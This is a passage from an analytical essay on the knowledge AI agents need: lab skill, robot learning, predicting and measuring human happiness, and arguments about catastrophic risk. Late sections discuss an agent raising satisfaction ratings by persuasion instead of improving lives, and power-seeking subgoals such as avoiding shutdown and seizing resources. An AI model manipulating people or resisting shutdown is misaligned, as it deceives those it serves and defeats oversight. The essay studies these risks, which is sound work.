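*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, signed up for 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory. They worked without a teacher on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without language models. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

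Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few successes are weak evidence in either direction. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

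Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A beginner with a 30% chance of success without a model would have about a 43% chance with one, but the interval runs from 22% to 79%. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without.

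Both groups could read, watch videos and practise, so the trial measured how much a model helps people who already have the internet, but not how much reading itself helps. It had no group with a human teacher, so we can't tell how much faster people could have learned from an expert. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show things that are hard to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. However, more than half of the people without models managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

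The results are even weaker evidence of what an AI system could do by itself. The models' only information about the beginners' work came from what the beginners typed or photographed, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture. The beginners also had to know what to ask and recognise bad advice. No model in the trial had its own cameras and robot arms, which could have let it watch its attempts fail and try again. AI companies have since replaced those models with more capable ones.

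### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers disagree about whether a skill consists of facts that someone could in principle write down. In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person can memorise a book of chess advice and still play badly. Ryle argued that skill cannot always come from consulting facts first. People can consult facts well or badly, so consulting one well would require first consulting another, and so on without end.

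Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They answered Ryle's argument by pointing out that people often act on a fact without thinking about it, such as the fact that turning a doorknob opens a door. But a woman who watches a cyclist may know that this is a way for her to ride and still fall off when she tries, so Stanley and Williamson also require her to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a form that can guide her movements.

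The disagreement makes little difference to what an agent can learn by reading, because the agent probably has to practise on either view. If Ryle is right, a book cannot pass on a skill just by listing facts. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the book may state the relevant fact, but in a form the agent can't use.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit, because "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve with a radius of about

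r = v² / (g·tan θ),

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of two degrees, the radius is about 73 metres. Few cyclists know this formula, and it would not help them, because they could not work it out quickly enough. A computer can work it out thousands of times a second, so a robot on a bicycle might well use it. Some knowledge is therefore tacit only because of the limits of the human learner.

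### A laser that nobody could build from articles

People with plenty of relevant experience may also be unable to learn a technique from text alone. *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), describes how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them.

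Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example of what the articles left out. A capacitor, which stores charge, sends a pulse of current through the laser's gas, and the pulse has to end before an arc can form. A long wire from the capacitor slows the pulse because it has a high inductance, meaning that it resists changes in current. The pulse length is roughly proportional to √(LC), where L is the inductance and C is the capacitance, so nine times the inductance makes the pulse three times as long. Physicists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

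This knowledge was easy to put into words once somebody had noticed it. An agent with a good model of physics could have calculated the effect if it had considered the length of the wire. Otherwise, it would have had a similar problem to the language models that had learned Newton's law but failed to identify it as relevant to a list of numbers.

Experts can also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found it impossible to make such electrodes. But a third laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory's laser worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

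Some authors left out details on purpose. Collins says the early articles served mainly to claim priority, and that some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. He accepts that a laboratory might have built the laser from publications alone. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory phoned its authors to check the measurements before following it. The study is therefore better evidence that the articles lacked the necessary knowledge than that no article could have contained it.

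Collins makes the stronger claim that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible to state. In a later book, reviewed by Taber (2013), he argues that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, whose members draw on it. Language models may pick up some of this knowledge, since they learn from text written by millions of people. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) found that repeating psychology experiments forces researchers to reflect on the tacit knowledge involved. Researchers can presumably then write some of it down.

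### How robots learn to move

A robot needs to know the forces, timing and small corrections that written instructions leave out. Teleoperation is one way to provide this knowledge. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compares this to puppeteering and notes how much patience it takes. People can also record their own movements without a robot, using a handheld gripper or sensors on their hands.

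Simulation is cheaper still, because a robot can practise in a virtual world without breaking anything. Goldberg says this works well for flying and walking but poorly for handling objects, which depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape where surfaces meet. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A neural network can also generate the examples. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* describes a robot that learned from generated movements to perform actions no operator had demonstrated. Robots can also improve by trying a task and learning from the result.

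Many recent systems combine these sources in a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a network that has learned from images and text, then learns to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Given an image o and an instruction l, the model learns to assign a high probability to the movements a that people actually made, by maximising the average of

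log π(a | o, l).

The network produces a movement by starting with random numbers and correcting them in five steps. Suppose the gripper should move 3 centimetres forward and the random starting value is −1. A well-trained network estimates the difference as 4 and adds a fifth of it at each step, which gives −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* (2025) reported that most leading models succeeded 30–60% of the time when real robots received instructions they had not seen in training. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that consistently succeeded at several tidying tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink, in three real homes it had never seen. But when *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested the same model on a set of benchmark tasks, the model succeeded in only 24% of its attempts at new ones. Even among tasks from its training, it always succeeded at taking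 meat off a grill but never at fitting an object onto a square peg.

In Xiaomi's results, the robots' performance depended heavily on what was unfamiliar and on how much data they had learned from. In the first four rows below, robots attempted four household tasks, such as storing shoes, in rooms they had never seen. The tasks were familiar because every version of the model had the same later training on robots. The versions differed only in how many hours of handheld gripper movements they had first learned from.

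| What is unfamiliar | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and objects | No gripper data | 26% |
| Rooms and objects | 2,500 hours of gripper data | 53% |
| Rooms and objects | 10,000 hours of gripper data | 69% |
| Rooms and objects | 20,000 hours of gripper data | 75% |
| The task itself, such as refilling a printer | Under 10 hours per new task on average, after general training | 75% |
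| The combination of steps, in simulated kitchens | 100 demonstrations of each training task | 32% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, while the last 10,000 added 6. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model that learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's prediction error by about the same amount, so each such reduction took twice as much additional data as the last.

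The result for new combinations is the least encouraging. In the same simulated kitchens, the model succeeded at 80% of single-step tasks and 57% of longer tasks it had trained on, but only 32% of longer tasks it had not trained on. The next-best model in the comparison succeeded at only 15% of that last group. The model evidently had many of the necessary skills but often failed to combine them.

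### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large vision-language model learns from. When he wrote, the largest reported dataset from teleoperated robots held about one year of data, which had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need another 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg does not expect it to take that long, and he recommends using conventional engineering to put robots to work on narrow tasks, so that they collect data while earning money. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages.

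One objection is that data collection has already sped up. The robotics company Generalist published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, with a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company then had 270,000 hours of recorded movements, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, it had half a million hours, or 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, it would still take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

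Most of this is not robot data in Goldberg's sense, because it comes from people with wearable devices and does not include commands to a robot's motors. But it may be good enough to train robots. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot learned to serve bread from 30 minutes of video of people doing it and succeeded 95% of the time. The same type of model trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded 65% of the time.

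Goldberg also doubts that robots can learn much from internet videos, because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from a flat image. The results from Zheng and colleagues are partial evidence against this. Their software's estimates of hand positions were noisy, yet training on them improved the robot's performance on every task they reported. But they used first-person recordings, which are probably easier to learn from than a typical cooking video on YouTube.

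Another objection is that a robot may need less data than a language model. Xiaomi's model started from a network that could already recognize shoes and printers, so it only had to learn how to handle them. Nobody knows how much data that takes. In a May talk, Jin (2026) said that large-scale training was not yet enough for robotics, and that even a slight change can make a familiar task unfamiliar.

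### One skill or many

Recent results suggest that most training in manual skills carries over from one task to another. Manual skill would be a stronger example of objective-specific knowledge if every task required its own long training. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares three models on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. A model that learned each task from scratch succeeded 19% of the time on average. The company's first pretrained model reached 64%, and its successor reached 99%. After half a million hours of general experience, the successor needed about an hour of robot demonstrations for each task, plus some practice and computation.

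These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose to publish, and it says other tasks have not reached 99%. Even 99% may be too low for long procedures. A robot that succeeded at each step with a probability of 0.99 would complete a 50-step laboratory procedure only about 61% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

Later in 2026, Generalist reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that a newer model could attempt tasks it described as simple and short after a single demonstration. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, the model's success rate on ten of these tasks averaged 59% after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after a little training on five minutes of data. Zheng and colleagues report success rates of up to 88% at folding shirts after one robot demonstration, though their model had already been trained on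 other folding.

For ordinary handling of objects, then, skill looks more like a general ability that an agent learns once and reuses, with a little more to learn for each new task. Companies can also copy a trained model to any number of similar robots, whereas every human apprentice has to start from scratch. The agent may have much more to learn for work unlike anything in its training data, such as a delicate measurement that only a few people in the world can make. It may also need to learn facts about particular equipment, such as how long the wire in a laser can be.

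Manual skill is therefore a weaker counterexample to goal-independent competence than it first appears. A robot that makes paperclips and one that cooks both need to grasp, lift and place things, so practice for one goal helps with the other. The larger difference is between goals that require physical work and goals that don't. An agent that has learned only from text could start proving theorems at once, but it would need thousands of hours of recorded movements to reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

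### Hired hands and finished machines

An agent could also leave the physical work to people who already have the skill. The beginners with language models in the trial resemble a team in which an AI system provides the knowledge and hires inexperienced people to do the physical work. Few of them completed the core sequence. Experienced technicians would probably have done much better, because they already have skills that nobody would need to put into words for them. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge between laser laboratories that Collins mapped, four involved people who moved for long periods.

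Buying a machine can remove the need for the skill to build it. One British laboratory that had failed to build a TEA laser bought one. This was easy partly because anyone can check whether a laser works. But an agent that hired someone to grow cells and couldn't tell healthy cells from unhealthy ones might pay for bad work and discover the problem months later. The seller may also refuse, and the agent needs money or influence to hire anyone.

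Hiring an expert or buying the product works only if somebody has already developed the skill. Nobody could have bought a TEA laser in 1967, because its inventors built the first one in 1968, by trial and error, after other people had assured them that the principle could not work. An agent whose goal requires a new skill would have to go through the same kind of trial and error itself or pay people to do it. Either way, it would have to wait for the results of each attempt, as it would when testing a drug.

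## Making people happy

People have long tried to make each other happy and have written a great deal about it, so a model trained on human writing starts with novels, diaries, advice columns and thousands of psychology experiments. However, "happy" can mean several things, and an agent may know much more about one of them than another.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to help a woman move to another city for a better-paid job. A year later, she may say she is satisfied with her life. She may also feel lonely most evenings and have given up friendships that mattered more than the money. The knowledge the agent needs depends on which of these outcomes its objective includes.

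| Target | Question about the move | What a model trained on writing holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Will she take the job? | Many accounts of how people behave | Her own history and circumstances |
| What people report | How will she rate her life next year? | What people in her position tend to say | Her own way of answering |
| What people feel | How pleasant are her evenings? | Descriptions of feelings by people who had them | Any direct check on the feeling itself |
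| Whether their lives go well | Was the move good for her? | Most of the theories that philosophers have proposed | A decision about which theory to use |

### Predicting what people do

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of decision. Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur, a single model meant to cover any experiment that someone can describe in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, wrote them out as text and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on them. The fine-tuning took five days on one graphics processor.

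They then tested Centaur on people who were not in the training data. At each step, they gave the model a person's choices so far, and it assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The average log-likelihoods in the paper imply that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. So even without that training, a general language model nearly matched models that psychologists had designed for these tasks. The comparison was a little unfair to the specialised models, since psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately.

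An agent that wants to change someone's life faces a harder prediction, because it can't see that person's next hundred choices in advance. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why the difference matters. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one, and the person switches a few rounds later. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch if it has to play the game by itself.

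When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and some runs never adapted. In another game, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same game (54.1 against 52.8). Both results can be right because two players can earn the same total in different ways.

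Centaur may also rely on patterns in the data that have little to do with the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of four experiments with an instruction to always press J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were worse than with the original instructions, so it had made some use of them. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes a similar criticism.

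Other critics object that matching behaviour doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises related concerns. An agent that only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this objection in familiar situations, but a model with the wrong mechanism is more likely to fail in new ones. Such models may still teach us about people, since *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories an AI system developed from Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to humans.

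Researchers also disagree about how well language models work out what other people believe. In a typical test, a story describes a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside thinks it contains. Michal Kosinski (2024) found that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman (2023) had found that an earlier model gave wrong answers after trivial changes, such as making the bag transparent. In *SimpleToM*, Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) found that models could infer a belief but often failed to use it. The models recognised that a shopper could not know about the mould inside a closed tin of crisps, but often predicted that she would report it instead of paying. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the results are little guide to current systems. But the mistake in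 *SimpleToM* resembles that of the models that knew Newton's law and did not apply it to a list of numbers.

### Predicting what people report

An agent that needs to predict how a particular woman will answer a question about her life could start by interviewing her. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version) then had to answer new questions as each person would.

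| Method | Share of survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a rough ceiling, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. With the interview and the surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prediction and that ceiling. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the often quoted 85% for an earlier version of these simulations was the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The same ratio is now 72.8/79.5, or about 92%.

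The two-hour interviews improved predictions of what people said, but not of their choices in games where they decided how much money to share or to trust a stranger with. The average error in the games was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 when people played again themselves. The simulations' choices were too close to whatever would earn the most. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found the same bias, and suggests that training a model to give helpful, correct answers may suppress the intuitive mistakes that people make.

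A less favourable test used questions on a wider range of subjects. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations of people who had each answered more than 500 questions with the same people in 19 new studies. The simulations were 74.8% accurate, while simulations based on demographic details alone were 74.6% accurate. Random answers scored 62.9%, because the measure gives credit for near misses. The detailed simulations predicted somewhat better which people would score higher than others, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones. Their group averages were also off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking eight people. Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because they used newer models and partly because they asked about politics and religion, where a person's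 other opinions are a good guide.

General models predict groups better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a specially trained system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 got 83% and 81% right after seeing only a few examples. On new questions, they estimated the spread of answers more accurately than the specialised system did. An agent that sets policy for a country could therefore start with a good idea of how its people would answer a survey, but an agent that advises one woman would first have to learn a lot about her.

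### How far a rating can be trusted

Surveys usually measure life satisfaction with a single question. Alan Krueger and David Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, put such questions to 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation between the two life-satisfaction ratings was 0.59. If the women's real satisfaction did not change in between, about 59% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Even a model that knew everyone's real satisfaction exactly could then have a correlation of no more than

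√0.59 ≈ 0.77

with their ratings.

Noise of this kind makes learning more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An agent that wants to know whether a policy raises average satisfaction needs about 1/0.59, or 1.7, times as many people as it would with a perfect measure. It could also ask the same person several times. By a standard formula, the average of four ratings has a reliability of

4 × 0.59 / (1 + 3 × 0.59) ≈ 0.85.

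Repeating a survey doesn't remove an error that affects everyone in the same way. The economist Angus Deaton (2012) found that Americans rated their lives much lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. The effect was almost as large as that of losing a job. An agent that wanted higher ratings could therefore raise them a lot by changing the order of the questions.

Another difficulty is deciding how much happiness each survey answer stands for, as Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose two people in one town are both "pretty happy", while in another town one person is "very happy" and the other is "not too happy". If "very happy" stands for 10 units of happiness, "pretty happy" for 5 and "not too happy" for 0, the towns have the same average. But if "pretty happy" stands for 8 units, the first town is happier, and if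 it stands for 2, the second is. The agent can't determine from the answers alone which town to imitate. It could look for other evidence, such as what people give up to move from one category to the next, but it would have to assume that their choices reflect their happiness.

### Changing the answer instead of the life

An agent that only wants good ratings might find it easier to talk people into them than to improve their lives. Language models are already very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' opinions on British policy in typed conversations, most lasting about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated,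 the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provide. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. False claims worked about as well as true ones.

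In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. All the conversations were typed, so people who meet a fundraiser in the street may react differently.

None of this required the AI system to know the other person well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on personalisation. One study found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a larger one found only small effects. A model that holds many facts about a subject may therefore need to learn little more to change what people say about it.

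However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not study ratings of life satisfaction, which may be harder to change than opinions about policy. But an agent whose only objective was to raise the ratings would not need a lasting effect, because it could schedule the conversation for the day before the survey.

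A designer may try to prevent this by training the agent on people's judgements of whether a life is going well. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that such feedback depends on what the judges believe has happened, not on what has happened. In their framework, a judge values an outcome by adding up the values of its features. Suppose the features are being well, worth a points, and seeming well, worth b points, and the judge always assumes that people who seem well are well. The judge's score for such a person is then

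a + b.

If the score is 10, the designer cannot tell whether a = 10 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 10. An agent that learned the wrong pair would meet its objective by making people seem well, even if they were not.

The ambiguity disappears if the judge also scores cases in which only one of the two features is present, such as a man who smiles at work and is miserable at home. If he scores 0, then b = 0 and a = 10. Novels and memoirs describe many such people, so a model trained on human writing has already been trained on many judgements of this kind. The difference between seeming well and being well is therefore probably not hard to learn for ordinary lives, but the agent must still be able to tell whether a particular person is well or only seems to be.

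### Which systems feel anything

The agent cannot check its measures of pleasant and unpleasant feelings against the feelings themselves. It can observe words, behaviour and brain activity, but it needs a theory to infer feelings from them. The choice of theory hardly matters for healthy adults, because nearly everyone agrees that a person who screams with a broken leg is in pain. The theories lead to different conclusions about cases less like this, such as insects, unresponsive patients and computers.

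Two leading theories disagree about what makes a system conscious. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters look for it mainly at the back of the brain. Under the workspace theory, a computer with the right flow of information might be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory say an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because its circuits have the wrong physical structure.

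The Cogitate Consortium (2025), which included supporters of both theories, published a test of the two in *Nature*, using predictions the supporters had agreed on in advance. The group showed 256 people pictures, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Other predictions of each theory succeeded, and neither side abandoned its theory.

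More experiments of this kind may well eliminate one of the theories as an account of the human brain. It is less clear whether they could settle the question for computers. The experimenters knew when people saw a picture because people could tell them, and the theories have to fit those reports. If we have no reason to trust a system's reports, we have nothing to check a theory against. For instance, a language model that describes its feelings may only be repeating the way people write about theirs.

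The disagreement could have a large effect on what an agent does. Suppose that the resources needed to support one person could run 1,000 simulated people who all behave as if they were delighted. An agent that maximised expected happiness would choose the simulations even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that they felt anything, since

0.01 × 1,000 = 10,

which is more than 1. It might never find out whether it had produced any happiness at all. If there is a fact about what the simulations feel and no evidence bears on it, the agent's learning cost is infinite. If there is no such fact, the designer has to decide what counts as a feeling, much as someone had to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

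### What Mary learns

If an agent feels nothing, some philosophers would say it must lack some knowledge of happiness, however much it reads. The best-known argument for this comes from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from books and a black-and-white television. He argued that when she leaves the room and sees a red tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

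Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red. A complete book about colour would not give her these abilities, just as a book about cycling does not enable its reader to ride. On their view, her gaining them therefore does not show that the world contains anything the book left out.

One objection is that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities. A woman who could not imagine colours would still know what red is like while she was looking at it. And if Stanley and Williamson are right about knowing how, Mary may learn a fact in gaining her new abilities, though perhaps an old fact in a new form. Jackson later gave up the argument and came to believe that Mary learns no new fact about the world.

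An agent that has read everything about pain but never felt any is in much the same position as Mary in her room. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, it lacks the ability to imagine pain. People use that ability to guess quickly how someone else will feel, but the agent could use other knowledge instead. It could predict which injuries people dread from what it has read, just as Mary could work out from her physical knowledge which colours people find soothing.

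If Jackson's original argument is right, the agent lacks some facts, but they would not help it predict behaviour. In 1982 he thought that the felt quality of an experience is an effect of the brain and has no effects of its own. Mary's predictions of what people say and do were therefore complete before she left the room. The missing facts would matter only if the agent's goal was about the feelings themselves and it had to judge an unfamiliar mind. A person knows at least one case, her own, in which a certain kind of brain activity comes with a certain feeling. An agent that felt nothing would have to rely on people's reports. But one case is a weak basis for conclusions about insects or computers, so people are not much better off.

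### Applying the word "cruel"

Even an agent that knew how everyone felt would not know whether their lives were going well. Some philosophers think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, others that it consists of getting what one wants, and others that it includes things such as friendship and knowledge whether or not one enjoys them. The theories differ on how well life is going for a man who is delighted with his marriage and never finds out that his wife despises him. The agent can read all three theories, but someone has to decide which one defines its goal.

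People mostly judge lives in less abstract terms, such as whether someone's parents were cruel or her friends loyal. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick" because someone who calls an act cruel both describes and condemns it. An agent meant to protect people from cruelty has to apply the concept to cases it has never seen.

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that nobody could identify cruel acts from a description of the acts alone. Cruel acts share no feature that an outsider could spot. A blow can be cruel, but so can a joke, a silence or a truthful remark, while a surgeon who causes much more pain may not be cruel at all. The cruel cases are connected by their significance to people who care about suffering and about how others treat it. An outsider who tried to learn a list of cruel acts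 without grasping this concern would not know which new acts belonged on it.

Simon Blackburn replied that the lack of a common shape is unsurprising and proves less than McDowell thought. The things people find funny may also have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. On this view, an outsider who could predict people's reactions could apply the word correctly, even though the acts had nothing else in common.

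The two views have nearly the same implications for an agent with a general world model. On either view, a model that described acts only in terms of force, movement and tissue damage would fail to recognise cruelty in new cases. It would also have to represent people's concerns and reactions, which a model that predicts human behaviour has to do anyway. A language model learns the word "cruelty" from people who have the concern behind it, so it may also pick up much of their outlook. The argument therefore shows that the concept of cruelty depends on knowledge about people, but not that an agent can't acquire this knowledge.

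### Understanding an outlook without sharing it

Williams thought an observer could understand an outlook without sharing it. An anthropologist who lives among people with unfamiliar values can learn to use their concepts as they do and anticipate what they will say about a new case. She doesn't have to adopt their values, but she does have to see what the concepts are for.

McDowell made the stronger claim in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) that a kind person who sees that a friend is hurt needs no further desire in order to be moved to help. On his view, someone who isn't moved does not see the situation in quite the same way. If he is right, an agent indifferent to suffering always misses something that a kind person perceives.

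Yudkowsky uses an imaginary paperclip maximiser to argue that a machine can miss something about value without being less capable. In Arbital's article on the orthogonality thesis, he supposes that the machine can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about value, and that it goes on making paperclips. If it can sort 10,000 new acts into cruel and not cruel exactly as people would, a philosopher who denies that it truly understands value has not identified anything it will get wrong. McDowell's stronger claim would count against the orthogonality thesis only if indifference to value led to mistakes in prediction.

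Some evidence on this comes from psychopaths, who tend to have little concern for other people. In a study of prisoners, James Blair (1995) found that psychopaths did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, the way other prisoners did. But Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, found that psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Both studies were small, and psychopaths may have learned much less as children because other people's distress did not hold their attention. If so, indifference hindered their learning about people, but it might not hinder an agent that learns by predicting billions of pages of text, whatever they are about.

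Imitating people's judgements is not enough if those judgements can be mistaken. In 1600, bear-baiting was a popular entertainment in London. A model trained only on writing from before then would probably predict, correctly, that most Londoners would not call it cruel. An agent whose goal was to prevent what people call cruel would therefore not stop bear-baiting. To prevent cruelty itself, the agent would need to know what those Londoners would have thought after learning more about animals and considering the matter for longer.

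A paid agent would face the same problem. Yudkowsky says we can build a "nice" AI to the extent that someone offered a billion dollars to be nice to a person could say how to do it. For much of everyday life, they could say a good deal. They could predict that most people would rather have friends than be lonely, and ask when they weren't sure. But before anyone can predict what people would think after reflection, someone must decide what kind of reflection counts. The Londoner might reach one conclusion after a year among farmers and another after a year among philosophers. An agent could in principle predict both conclusions and still need someone to tell it which one its goal refers to.

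## Whether these knowledge costs weaken the arguments for catastrophic risk

An agent that wants to make people happy may spend years finding out what that involves, and an agent that wants a new drug has to wait for patients to respond. It may seem reassuring that such agents can't achieve their goals quickly. People who expect catastrophic risks from advanced AI can reply with a short argument:

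1. A capable agent with the wrong goal is dangerous mainly because of its generic subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.
2. Much the same knowledge serves these subgoals, whatever the final goal is.
3. An agent can therefore be dangerous before it knows how to achieve its final goal.

A stronger version adds that ignorance increases the danger, because an agent that lacks knowledge has a further reason to take over computers, instruments and laboratories. In the standard illustration, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis (recounted in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

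Such a machine could not know in advance how much computing the proof would take, and if the proof were its only goal, it would have no reason to limit how much it used.

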